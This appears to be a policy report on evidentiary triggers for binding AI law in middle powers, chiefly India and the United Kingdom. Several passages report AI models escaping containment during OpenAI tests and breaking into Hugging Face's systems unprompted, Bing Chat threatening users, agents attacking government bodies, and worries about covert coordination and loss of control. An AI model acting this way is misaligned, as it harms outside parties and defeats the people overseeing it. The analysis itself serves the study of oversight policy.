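# How middle powers decide when evidence justifies binding AI law

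## What an evidentiary trigger is and why middle powers need one

An evidentiary trigger is the evidence a government treats as enough to move from voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence to binding law. Voluntary guidance means principles, codes of practice and testing frameworks that a company can ignore without penalty. Binding law imposes legal duties backed by sanctions, through either a new statute or regulations under an existing one. Many governments began with guidance and promised to legislate if the evidence called for it, but nobody can hold them to that promise without knowing what evidence they had in mind.

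Some governments have announced a test for when to pass binding AI law. That test is the stated trigger, while the actual trigger is whatever event or argument preceded the decision. The two can differ, as when a ministry promises a patient review of existing statutes and then legislates after a scandal. Anyone who knows only the promise will misjudge what would lead that ministry to legislate next time.

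India, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Canada, Brazil, Australia, South Korea and Japan all face this question as middle powers, meaning states outside the United States, China and the European Union that have real regulatory capacity and market weight. The label is loose. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls one class of middle powers "technological swing states" and criticizes research on the US–China rivalry for mostly studying the superpowers.

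An AI system can cause harm through misuse or through alignment failure, and the difference affects what counts as evidence. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, as when a criminal has a model write malware. In an alignment failure, the system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than a hundred experts, treats malicious use separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control.

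A clear case of alignment failure occurred in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, several of the company's models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to attack an outside firm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

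Most law applies to people, so a prosecutor can use an old statute to charge someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* of September 2026, Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that AI agents had recently done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". Where no human intended the act, a court has to ask what duties the developer owed, and existing law may contain few.

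### Five kinds of trigger

Governments have relied on five kinds of evidence, or of substitute for evidence.

- A harm record is a body of documented cases of harm that has already happened. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is an example: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty scientists that the UN General Assembly set up, reports that it now circulates more frequently online.
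- A gap in existing law. Officials who apply a gap test ask whether current law already deals with a harm, and they support new law only where it does not. A country with a working fraud statute would need no special offence for AI-written scams, but it might need one for fake sexual images if its law covers only real photographs.
- A capability signal is evidence from tests or use that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done it. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues recount, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
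- A compute threshold is a legal line at some number of computing operations used to train a model. A law might, for instance, oblige a developer to register any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
- Categories of risky use that legislators fix in advance. They list uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and duties then attach to any system that a company puts to those uses. The European Union's AI Act is the familiar model.

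Somebody has to discover a harm, a legal gap or a dangerous capability before a government can act on it. With compute thresholds and fixed categories, however, legislators judge once which systems are likely to be dangerous, and the law then applies to each new system without fresh proof. This is faster but less accurate, because a large model may be harmless and a small one may be dangerous.

### The evidence dilemma

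AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early risks adopting rules that do nothing or do harm, and such rules can become entrenched. A government that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter about the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two statements are not independent. However, the panel's members come from every region, with at least one from each of the eight countries named above, and they affirm broad agreement with its findings.

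The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held and a bill took two years to pass, leading systems could complete such tasks about 11 to 64 times as long when the bill came into force as when it was drafted.

Acting early carries an equally concrete risk, because the measures a statute relies on can become outdated and statutes are slow to amend. A legislator trying to identify the most capable models a few years ago would naturally have chosen training compute, since developers then improved their models largely through bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computing power when a model is used. A threshold on training compute therefore tracks capability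 less well than it once did.

The dilemma is sharper for risks that may arise from future capabilities, where researchers depend on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. If a failure is rare and very severe, the first recorded harm could be a catastrophe. By contrast, evidence on fake media and cybersecurity is now fairly robust. Harm from scams and fake images also builds up case by case, so a late law still protects future victims. A government that waits for recorded harm will therefore tend to legislate on misuse before alignment failure, regardless of which is more dangerous.

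Assessments of the graver danger, loss of control, also become outdated quickly. Loss of control means that nobody controls an AI system and there is no clear path to regaining control. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it. That judgement may still hold, since OpenAI did stop its agents in July 2026. But those agents had broken into another company's systems without anyone ordering them to, only five months after the report.

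The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch, saying that the cost of waiting is rising and urging leaders to act without delay (United Nations, 2026).

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about how much proof legislators should demand. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors, argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to calls for a high standard, and the 2024 article is one of its main targets. The idea has also affected legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill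 on catastrophic AI risks, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science.

The case for a high standard of evidence is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Legislators who act on a guess can't tell whether their law has missed its target. Supporters of a high standard therefore want to know the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. For example, if the main obstacle to making biological weapons is getting the materials, checks on the sellers would reduce the danger with or without AI, and restrictions on models might achieve very little.

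*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on such evidence as it accumulates. Bommasani finds no real mechanism for forming consensus on AI policy and wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to supply one. He proposes following the UN's climate panel, whose authors work towards agreement through debate instead of voting, use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty, and attach their dissents.

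Supporters also want governments to decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. The 2024 article called for such a blueprint, which would amount to a published list of evidentiary triggers. This has a political advantage because people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure easily, so subtle bias in a model gets less attention than open abuse. Industry also does much of the research, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most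 papers at NeurIPS in 2023. A clean safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

The paper also cites the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which the industries concerned called for more research to delay regulation. These cases are a fair warning about motives, but a weaker guide to how likely a feared danger is to be real, because in all of them the danger turned out to be real. The paper does not list feared dangers that faded, which would suggest lower odds.

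Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful to a legislator. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is also a reason to make developers record and report more, and to do so soon.

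They list fifteen such measures. Governments could require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) to register them, assess their risks, admit independent assessors, document how they would shut a system down, and report substantial incidents. The list also includes legal protection for whistleblowers. Compute thresholds are tolerable for this purpose, because a company wrongly covered by one would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork.

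The argument for making documentation compulsory is that companies otherwise have an incentive not to record dangers. Lawyers advise against writing them down because an opposing attorney may later produce the document in court. A voluntary regime therefore puts firms that keep careful records at a disadvantage. Under a general duty to document, every firm has to keep records, and courts and the public can compare firms' practices. One worry is that the companies would still write most of these documents themselves, which is presumably why outside assessors matter so much to the scheme.

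Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the measures are burdensome. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to carry out the most burdensome ones, though this reply is less relevant to smaller firms that a crude threshold would also cover. The second objection is that reporting duties lead to stricter law. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

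Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Bommasani grants that industry influence over AI research is a concern, but argues that conflict-of-interest procedures can manage it.

The two sides are closer on what to do now than their titles suggest. By 2025 the advocates of evidence-based policy were asking governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose their safety practices, collect reports of harm after release and shield independent researchers from legal threats. Most of these measures are also on the list of fifteen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, likewise recommends that policymakers seek "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier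 developers.

The remaining dispute is over what governments should do by default when good evidence has not arrived. Casper and colleagues count further waiting as a decision with its own downsides, while Bommasani's side worries more about a heavy commitment that proves mistaken. This disagreement matters a good deal for bans and licences but much less for reporting duties, and neither side offers much support to a government that puts off reporting duties for lack of evidence.

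### Why the choice is harder with few developers at home

All of this assumes a government that can see what developers are doing and make them comply. Middle powers are poorly placed on both counts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

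Private companies produced 91% of those models, so they make most of the decisions about testing and release. The panel adds that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, and most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves. A middle power therefore tends to get evidence of a model's capabilities second-hand.

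Such a government also can't simply rely on evidence of harm from abroad. The research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use a local language and mobile money platforms. Safeguards designed for other patterns of use might not work against it.

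Middle powers do have customers, and a government can make reporting or testing a condition of selling an AI product in its market. Chatham House, the London policy institute, counts regulatory leadership among the things that can raise a middle power's standing, alongside chip manufacturing and affordable energy. But this leverage has limits. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, thinks that if much of the world adopted rules that slowed AI's spread and revenue, the great powers' domestic markets might still be enough to sustain further progress, though with less ambitious investment. A developer can also withhold a model from a country that sets such conditions, and fear of this has influenced the British debate.

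Leicht concludes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that hoping to steer frontier development from outside the United States and China is "untenable", and that safety advocates in middle powers should work on making AI use go well at home. This is largely persuasive as a claim about leverage, because conditions of sale apply to products and affect research only indirectly. But a middle power that follows this advice is still exposed to failures that begin before any sale. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no country could have blocked its sale. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. A government without its own access had to rely on those announcements.

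## India: from no new law to a promised consultation

In November 2025 the Indian government published an AI framework that rejected a dedicated law for the time being. In October 2026 its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks had crossed a threshold and that the time had come for a law. He promised a consultation paper by early November, but it had not appeared by 6 December.

The framework is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The committee wrote the guidelines from a draft that the ministry had published that January, which had drawn more than 2,500 submissions.

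### Why the committee saw no need for a new law

The committee checked whether existing laws left gaps that AI legislation would need to fill. In its examples, the Information Technology Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, already cover impersonating someone with a deepfake, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers training models on personal data without consent. Because existing laws could deal with many of the risks, the committee concluded that India needed no separate AI law "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks".

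The data protection act was a weaker example than it looked. Parliament had passed it in August 2023, but it was not yet in force when the committee wrote because the government had not finished the rules to implement it.

The committee also wanted to protect growth. It said the main goal for now was to use AI for economic development and competitiveness, and one of its seven principles ranks responsible innovation above "cautionary restraint" when other things are equal. It therefore preferred to have sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance, oversee how AI is used rather than regulate the technology itself. This approach suits a faulty lending model, which has an obvious regulator, much better than a failure during a developer's own testing, when the model isn't yet used in any sector.

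Where the committee's gap test revealed gaps in existing law, the committee proposed to review or amend the statute concerned and did not treat the gap as a reason for an AI act. India bans prenatal sex selection, and the committee worried that clinics could misuse AI models that read radiology images to learn the sex of a foetus. In the Information Technology Act of 2000, the term "intermediary" covers telecom companies, search engines and cybercafés. Intermediaries have legal immunity for other people's content if they do not modify it. The committee thought this immunity probably did not extend to many systems that generate content, and it wanted Parliament to make the position clear.

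### The conditions for new law

The committee set out several conditions for binding rules in different parts of the document, and they call for different kinds of evidence. The government may add rights or obligations if existing regulation cannot cope with emerging risks to individuals, which is the gap test again. Voluntary measures can supply an evidence base for binding rules, and regulators may make some of those measures compulsory as the industry matures. The action plan also provides for new laws to account for "emerging risks and capabilities", so new capabilities could count as evidence too. But it puts those laws in the last of three stages, after the government has amended existing statutes and opened a national database of AI incidents.

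In most of the document, the committee favoured basing regulation on recorded harm. It wanted India to build its own risk assessment framework based on empirical evidence of harm. It advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, such as a number of incidents or a level of severity, and the three stages have no dates. A minister could announce at almost any time that the time for a law had or had not come, and nobody could use the Guidelines to prove the minister wrong.

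The committee was vaguest about alignment failure. It listed loss of control among six categories of risk and warned that advanced systems might create covert protocols or coordinate with one another, but it did not say what evidence of such behaviour would justify a law. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to follow, as in algorithmic trading.

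### The incidents database

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to gather the evidence of harm it wanted. Officials would use the database to learn what kinds of harm AI causes in India, and how and when they occur, and would base the risk framework on the findings.

Sector regulators or other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a central system would query them and collect their data. Companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals could submit reports voluntarily. The committee wanted protocols to keep companies' reports confidential and wanted people to be able to report without the threat of penalties, presumably because firms would not volunteer failures that could get them fined. Analysts would look for patterns and pass them to policymakers. The system would use the existing reporting channels of CERT-In, the national agency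 that handles cyber incidents. People seeking a remedy would complain to the company through a separate channel. The committee left open who would run the central system.

The committee also gave two definitions of an incident. Its discussion of the database used the OECD's definition, which covers only events that lead to harm. The definition in its glossary is broader and includes a system behaving unpredictably in a way that could cause harm. The committee did not choose between them, so it is unclear whether the database would include near misses.

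Ravindran had put his name to a stricter design a month earlier. Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a discussion paper from IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, proposed an independent ombudsman to run the database and four channels for reports:

- Developers, deployers and providers of high-risk systems would have to report every incident.
- Organisations behind lower-risk systems would report voluntarily.
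- Journalists, civil society groups and members of the public could report what they had experienced or seen.
- A closed community of trusted contributors would pass on cases from developers and whistleblowers.

Software would add cases from news stories, court filings and foreign databases. People could report through a website or WhatsApp, in regional languages and anonymously if they wished. An analyst would check each report, but would not reject one just because it lacked a verifiable source. The analyst would then rank cases by factors such as how many people they affected and how fast they spread. Raju and Ravindran proposed taking deadlines from existing law, so a company whose AI system leaked personal data would have 72 hours to report the leak. Regulators could later impose fines or order a system out of use.

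The case for mandatory incident reporting is that voluntary reporting leaves gaps. Raju and Ravindran surveyed existing AI incident databases and found that none could require AI companies to report, which led to under-reporting. They give the example of an application used in ten regions where only four or five communities report problems. Anyone relying on those reports would misjudge the harm, even if every report were honest.

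Raju and Ravindran's own scheme, however, would have started slowly. As they acknowledge, India has no official classification of AI systems by risk, so nobody could yet say which companies the duty would bind. The experts they consulted advised using the database only to collect reports at first, and for monitoring and regulation later. Raju and Ravindran also define near misses, but the compulsory channel covers incidents, which by their definition involve harm.

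Neither design appears to be running. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office dated 15 February 2026, still listed the working database as a medium-term task and only the groundwork as a short-term one. No announcement of a launch had surfaced by early December. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, because a regulator could be testing a local database without publicity. But a national system that depends on reports from companies and the public would be hard to run unnoticed.

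The state of India's AI Safety Institute is also unclear. The committee called it "recently established" and wanted it to test AI systems and advise policymakers. Yet on 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, which suggests that the institute had had little impact.

### Binding rules on deepfakes

The government repeated its position to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025. It said that existing laws and sector regulators could govern AI and that India did not need a single AI law across sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

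Two months later, India had binding rules on one kind of AI output. Amendments to the IT rules of 2021 took effect on 20 February 2026, 107 days after the ministry released the Guidelines. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) summarises the amendments, which define synthetic content as audio or visual material that is created or altered with AI and appears authentic. They exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as X and Instagram must take down synthetic content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The government has since proposed that labels on synthetic videos stay visible throughout.

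The committee had called deepfakes a growing menace and asked for immediate action, but it recommended a committee of experts on standards and a review of the law. The ministry went further and set a deadline for platforms. It had no national incidents database, which the press office was still describing as a future task five days before the rules took effect. There was little need for a database to show that deepfakes cause harm, because victims complain and journalists can show the pictures. The rules also came weeks after the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. The ministry didn't need a new bill because it could amend rules under an existing Act.

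This complicates the claim that existing law was enough. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, later said the legal process had been adequate for India's first concerns about AI because the ministry had made new rules under existing laws. By that standard, existing law passes the gap test whenever officials can use it to write the missing rule. A government that uses the test this way can regulate a good deal while still saying it needs no AI law.

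### The argument for a separate law

By late April 2026 the government had formed the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body much like one the committee had recommended. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that senior officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework covering every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models. One official said that India had rules for internet companies but that AI posed different challenges, and that AI companies had to answer to domestic law. The official was pointing to a gap in existing rules and did not tie the argument to any incident.

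Vaishnaw made a similar point in June, when he told the news agency PTI that India's information technology law predated the rapid rise of AI and that a new framework might be necessary. On 3 July, at a cybersecurity industry event in Delhi, Krishnan said that he and the minister had always intended to look at regulation when the time was right, and that "the time is getting right" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He told reporters that officials could draft a bill, but he could not say when it would come out.

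Hugging Face did not disclose the break-in by OpenAI's models, the year's clearest alignment failure, until 16 July, so it cannot have prompted Krishnan's remark, Vaishnaw's interview or the plan that officials described in April. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability is a more plausible influence on Krishnan, who was speaking at a cybersecurity event, but neither Kumar nor The Pioneer reports that he mentioned it.

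The same day, Krishnan said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after viral videos showed people using one of them to disable electric rickshaws remotely. The case concerned connected vehicles, not AI, but it shows how evidence can reach the ministry. A few videos were enough to prompt the request, without a database or statistical record of harm.

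The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem to have initially changed the ministry's public position. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told the lower house that AI could increase cyber risks by automating reconnaissance and helping attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) lists the defensive measures he described: AI tools to detect malicious domains, exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, a professional certificate in AI security, and guidelines for equipment manufacturers. These measures prepare Indian organisations for attacks but place no duty on the developer of a model that carries one out.

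On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month and said that safety was its most important subject, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

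On 23 October Vaishnaw went further, telling a conference in Delhi that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper would now come in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change. The next day the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy opened its report, *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026) ("A law to control AI?"), by describing worldwide concern about models that break the controls placed on them and act in secret. This describes alignment failure fairly well, but the framing is the newspaper's and Vaishnaw may not have shared it.

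### What moved the ministry

The government has not followed the order of the committee's plan.

| Step | Stage in the committee's plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-ministerial AI group | Short term | Formed by late April 2026 |
| National incidents database | Medium term, after short-term groundwork | No announced launch |
| Amendments to existing law | Medium term | Synthetic-media rules in force since 20 February 2026 |
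| New laws for emerging risks and capabilities | Long term | Minister in favour; consultation paper overdue |

Vaishnaw and Krishnan did not cite the database in any of these remarks, and it probably had no reports to cite, since no national database was known to be running. The committee had wanted evidence of harm to guide policy, but the ministry seems to have drawn its reasons from sources other than the database.

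Deepfakes explain the February rules, but they explain the proposed law less well, even though Vaishnaw cited them in October. The February rules already cover deepfakes, and Krishnan said in July that existing provisions had been adequate for that concern. The ministry has not publicly argued that the three-hour deadline has failed.

Cyber threats and more capable models fit the timing better. Krishnan spoke at a cybersecurity event about new threats as the technology evolves. Vaishnaw's "threshold" also sounds more like a judgement about how dangerous AI has become than a count of the people it has harmed. This evidence is circumstantial, and the motive may be simpler. Officials were already saying in April that AI companies should answer to Indian law, and a government can want that without any new finding about risk.

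The ministry has arguably been consistent. The committee rejected a law only "at this stage" and on the risks as it then saw them, and it foresaw new laws for new capabilities. On this reading, Vaishnaw did what the Guidelines allow, though sooner than expected. But the committee based its conclusion on an assessment of risks, and none of the officials pointed to a revised one. Without it, outsiders can't tell which risk officials think now justifies a law, or whether the minister would be as satisfied with a law aimed at deepfakes as with one aimed at systems that escape their developers' control.

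### The delayed paper

On 6 December the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

Those concerns had become acute the day before, when the "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government first.

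This capability signal is awkward for India because it concerns systems that any digital economy depends on, yet the public statement gives a ministry in Delhi little it could check or write into a rule. The statement can't explain why the paper missed its original date, because the paper was already four weeks late when the companies issued the statement. Hindustan Times links the statement and the delay only by their timing. The ministry may have had other advances in mind.

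Ordinary slowness could also explain why the paper is late, without any breakthrough in cryptography. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that members had not yet prepared it.

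If the ministry's explanation is true, evidence of growing capability has given it reasons both to legislate and to wait. In October Vaishnaw cited growing risks as a reason to legislate, and in December the ministry cited new models as a reason to delay asking the public how to do so. A short pause to update a paper on AI safety to cover new models would be sensible. A longer one would be hard to justify on these grounds, because a consultation paper binds nobody and can include questions about the new models as well as answers. Major advances also now arrive every few months, so a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may never publish.

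In the meantime, the ministry can make further rules under the Information Technology Act, as it did in February. The February rules bind platforms that carry synthetic content, but would not apply to a developer whose model escapes a test environment abroad.

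## United Kingdom: a pledged frontier AI law and the fear of losing model access

The British government set out its conditions for binding AI law in February 2024, 21 months before India's committee set out its own. Labour won the general election that July after promising, without conditions, to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was arguing that such a law might lead Britain to lose access to those models.

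### The conditions of February 2024

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* sets out the conditions. It was the response of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government to a consultation on its white paper of the year before. The government wanted existing regulators to oversee most AI according to how people use it. The most capable general-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because a flaw in one could cause harm in many sectors at once and no single regulator was responsible for it.

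Ministers expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". But they worried that an early law could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. They would therefore legislate only if they concluded that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- officials had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
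- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding measures would reduce risk significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

Ministers could meet these conditions with a capability signal, since none of them requires anyone to have been harmed. But the list is harder to satisfy than India's gap test, which corresponds to only one of the five items. Every item also depends on the government's own judgement, so no event could oblige ministers to agree that the conditions had been met.

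They had already partly conceded the gap in existing law. In the same document, they wrote that many legal frameworks "may not effectively mitigate" the risks of the most capable models and that regulators can struggle to enforce rules on the people who design and train them. Their example was a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. The tool turns out to discriminate against applicants. Equality law would usually make the firm liable, even though it might be unable to find or fix the fault.

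Any new duties would apply to a small number of developers. Officials would identify them by the compute used to train their models and by how well those models performed on tests of dangerous capabilities, and would revise the thresholds as the technology changed. The capability tests could catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to meet the compute threshold.

The government left open which risks a law should cover, when regulators should step in, and when they might need to pause a model's development. In *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, lawyers at Cooley expected an update on these duties by the end of 2024. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, welcomed the recognition that binding requirements would be necessary but worried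 that the government was moving too slowly.

### Labour's pledge

Labour's promise went further. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information from their tests, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly reported. The manifesto did not make this regulation conditional on further evidence. The rules would apply to a company because of the kind of model it built, much as they would under a compute threshold.

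The wording soon weakened. At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads a speech in which ministers list the laws they plan to pass. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered that July, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The Independent noted that the AI bill some had expected was missing. Bird & Bird's lawyers found nothing in the speech or the official briefing notes about what a law would contain.

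In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. That June it reported that Kyle, by then technology secretary, wanted a broader bill in the next session that would also cover copyright. The next session opened in May 2026, 22 months after the first King's Speech, and ministers again announced no AI bill. The government did keep the manifesto's other promise on AI, a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes.

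No minister had justified the delay by saying that frontier models had proved safer than Labour thought in 2024. If the Guardian's account is right, relations with the United States were delaying the bill almost two years before Reynolds publicly made a similar argument.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

Without a law, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. More than a hundred technical specialists there test frontier models before and after release, research ways to make them safer and share what they learn with other governments and with companies. They do not certify any model as "safe" because, as the UK government said in 2024, it is not clear that existing methods could justify doing so.

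AISI is not a regulator. If its staff find a dangerous capability, they can raise it with the developer, suggest safeguards and alert the rest of government. They cannot make the developer hand over a model, change it or delay its release. They get models early because leading companies pledged priority access around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Companies benefit because outside experts may find a flaw before customers do, but they can withdraw at any time.

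Ministers appear to have worried about losing access to models in autumn 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to unreleased models (Narayan, 2026). He confirmed that AISI's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers would have had little need to spend weeks on this if they had regarded the access as secure. The US government's involvement also suggests that AISI depends on Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'.

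In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's task to that of the factory inspectors the government first appointed in 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. This is a good argument for employing experts, as AISI does, but the 1833 inspectors also had a statutory right to enter the mills, and AISI's scientists have no right of entry.

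### Pressure for a law in autumn 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, which led members of Parliament to question whether voluntary arrangements were enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether the government was considering new statutory ones.

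Ten days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action too, but for different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mostly about harm that people in Britain already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also objected that AI developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

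Narayan did not commit either way. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By then there were reports of AI agents from American laboratories attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

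Narayan said Britain didn't need a bill because it had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS whom Breese quotes, said this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, but it probably commits no crime. The larger problem is that Narayan's argument concerns only models built in Britain. The agents in the news came from abroad, and a model trained in California can break into a British network without infringing copyright in Britain.

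In October Narayan sounded readier to act. He told his audience on the 12th that "we will legislate wherever necessary", though he did not say what would make it necessary, and he argued that no single country could deal with these challenges alone. His written statement said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, so that it dealt better with loss of control, possibly by adding a way to identify and report near misses.

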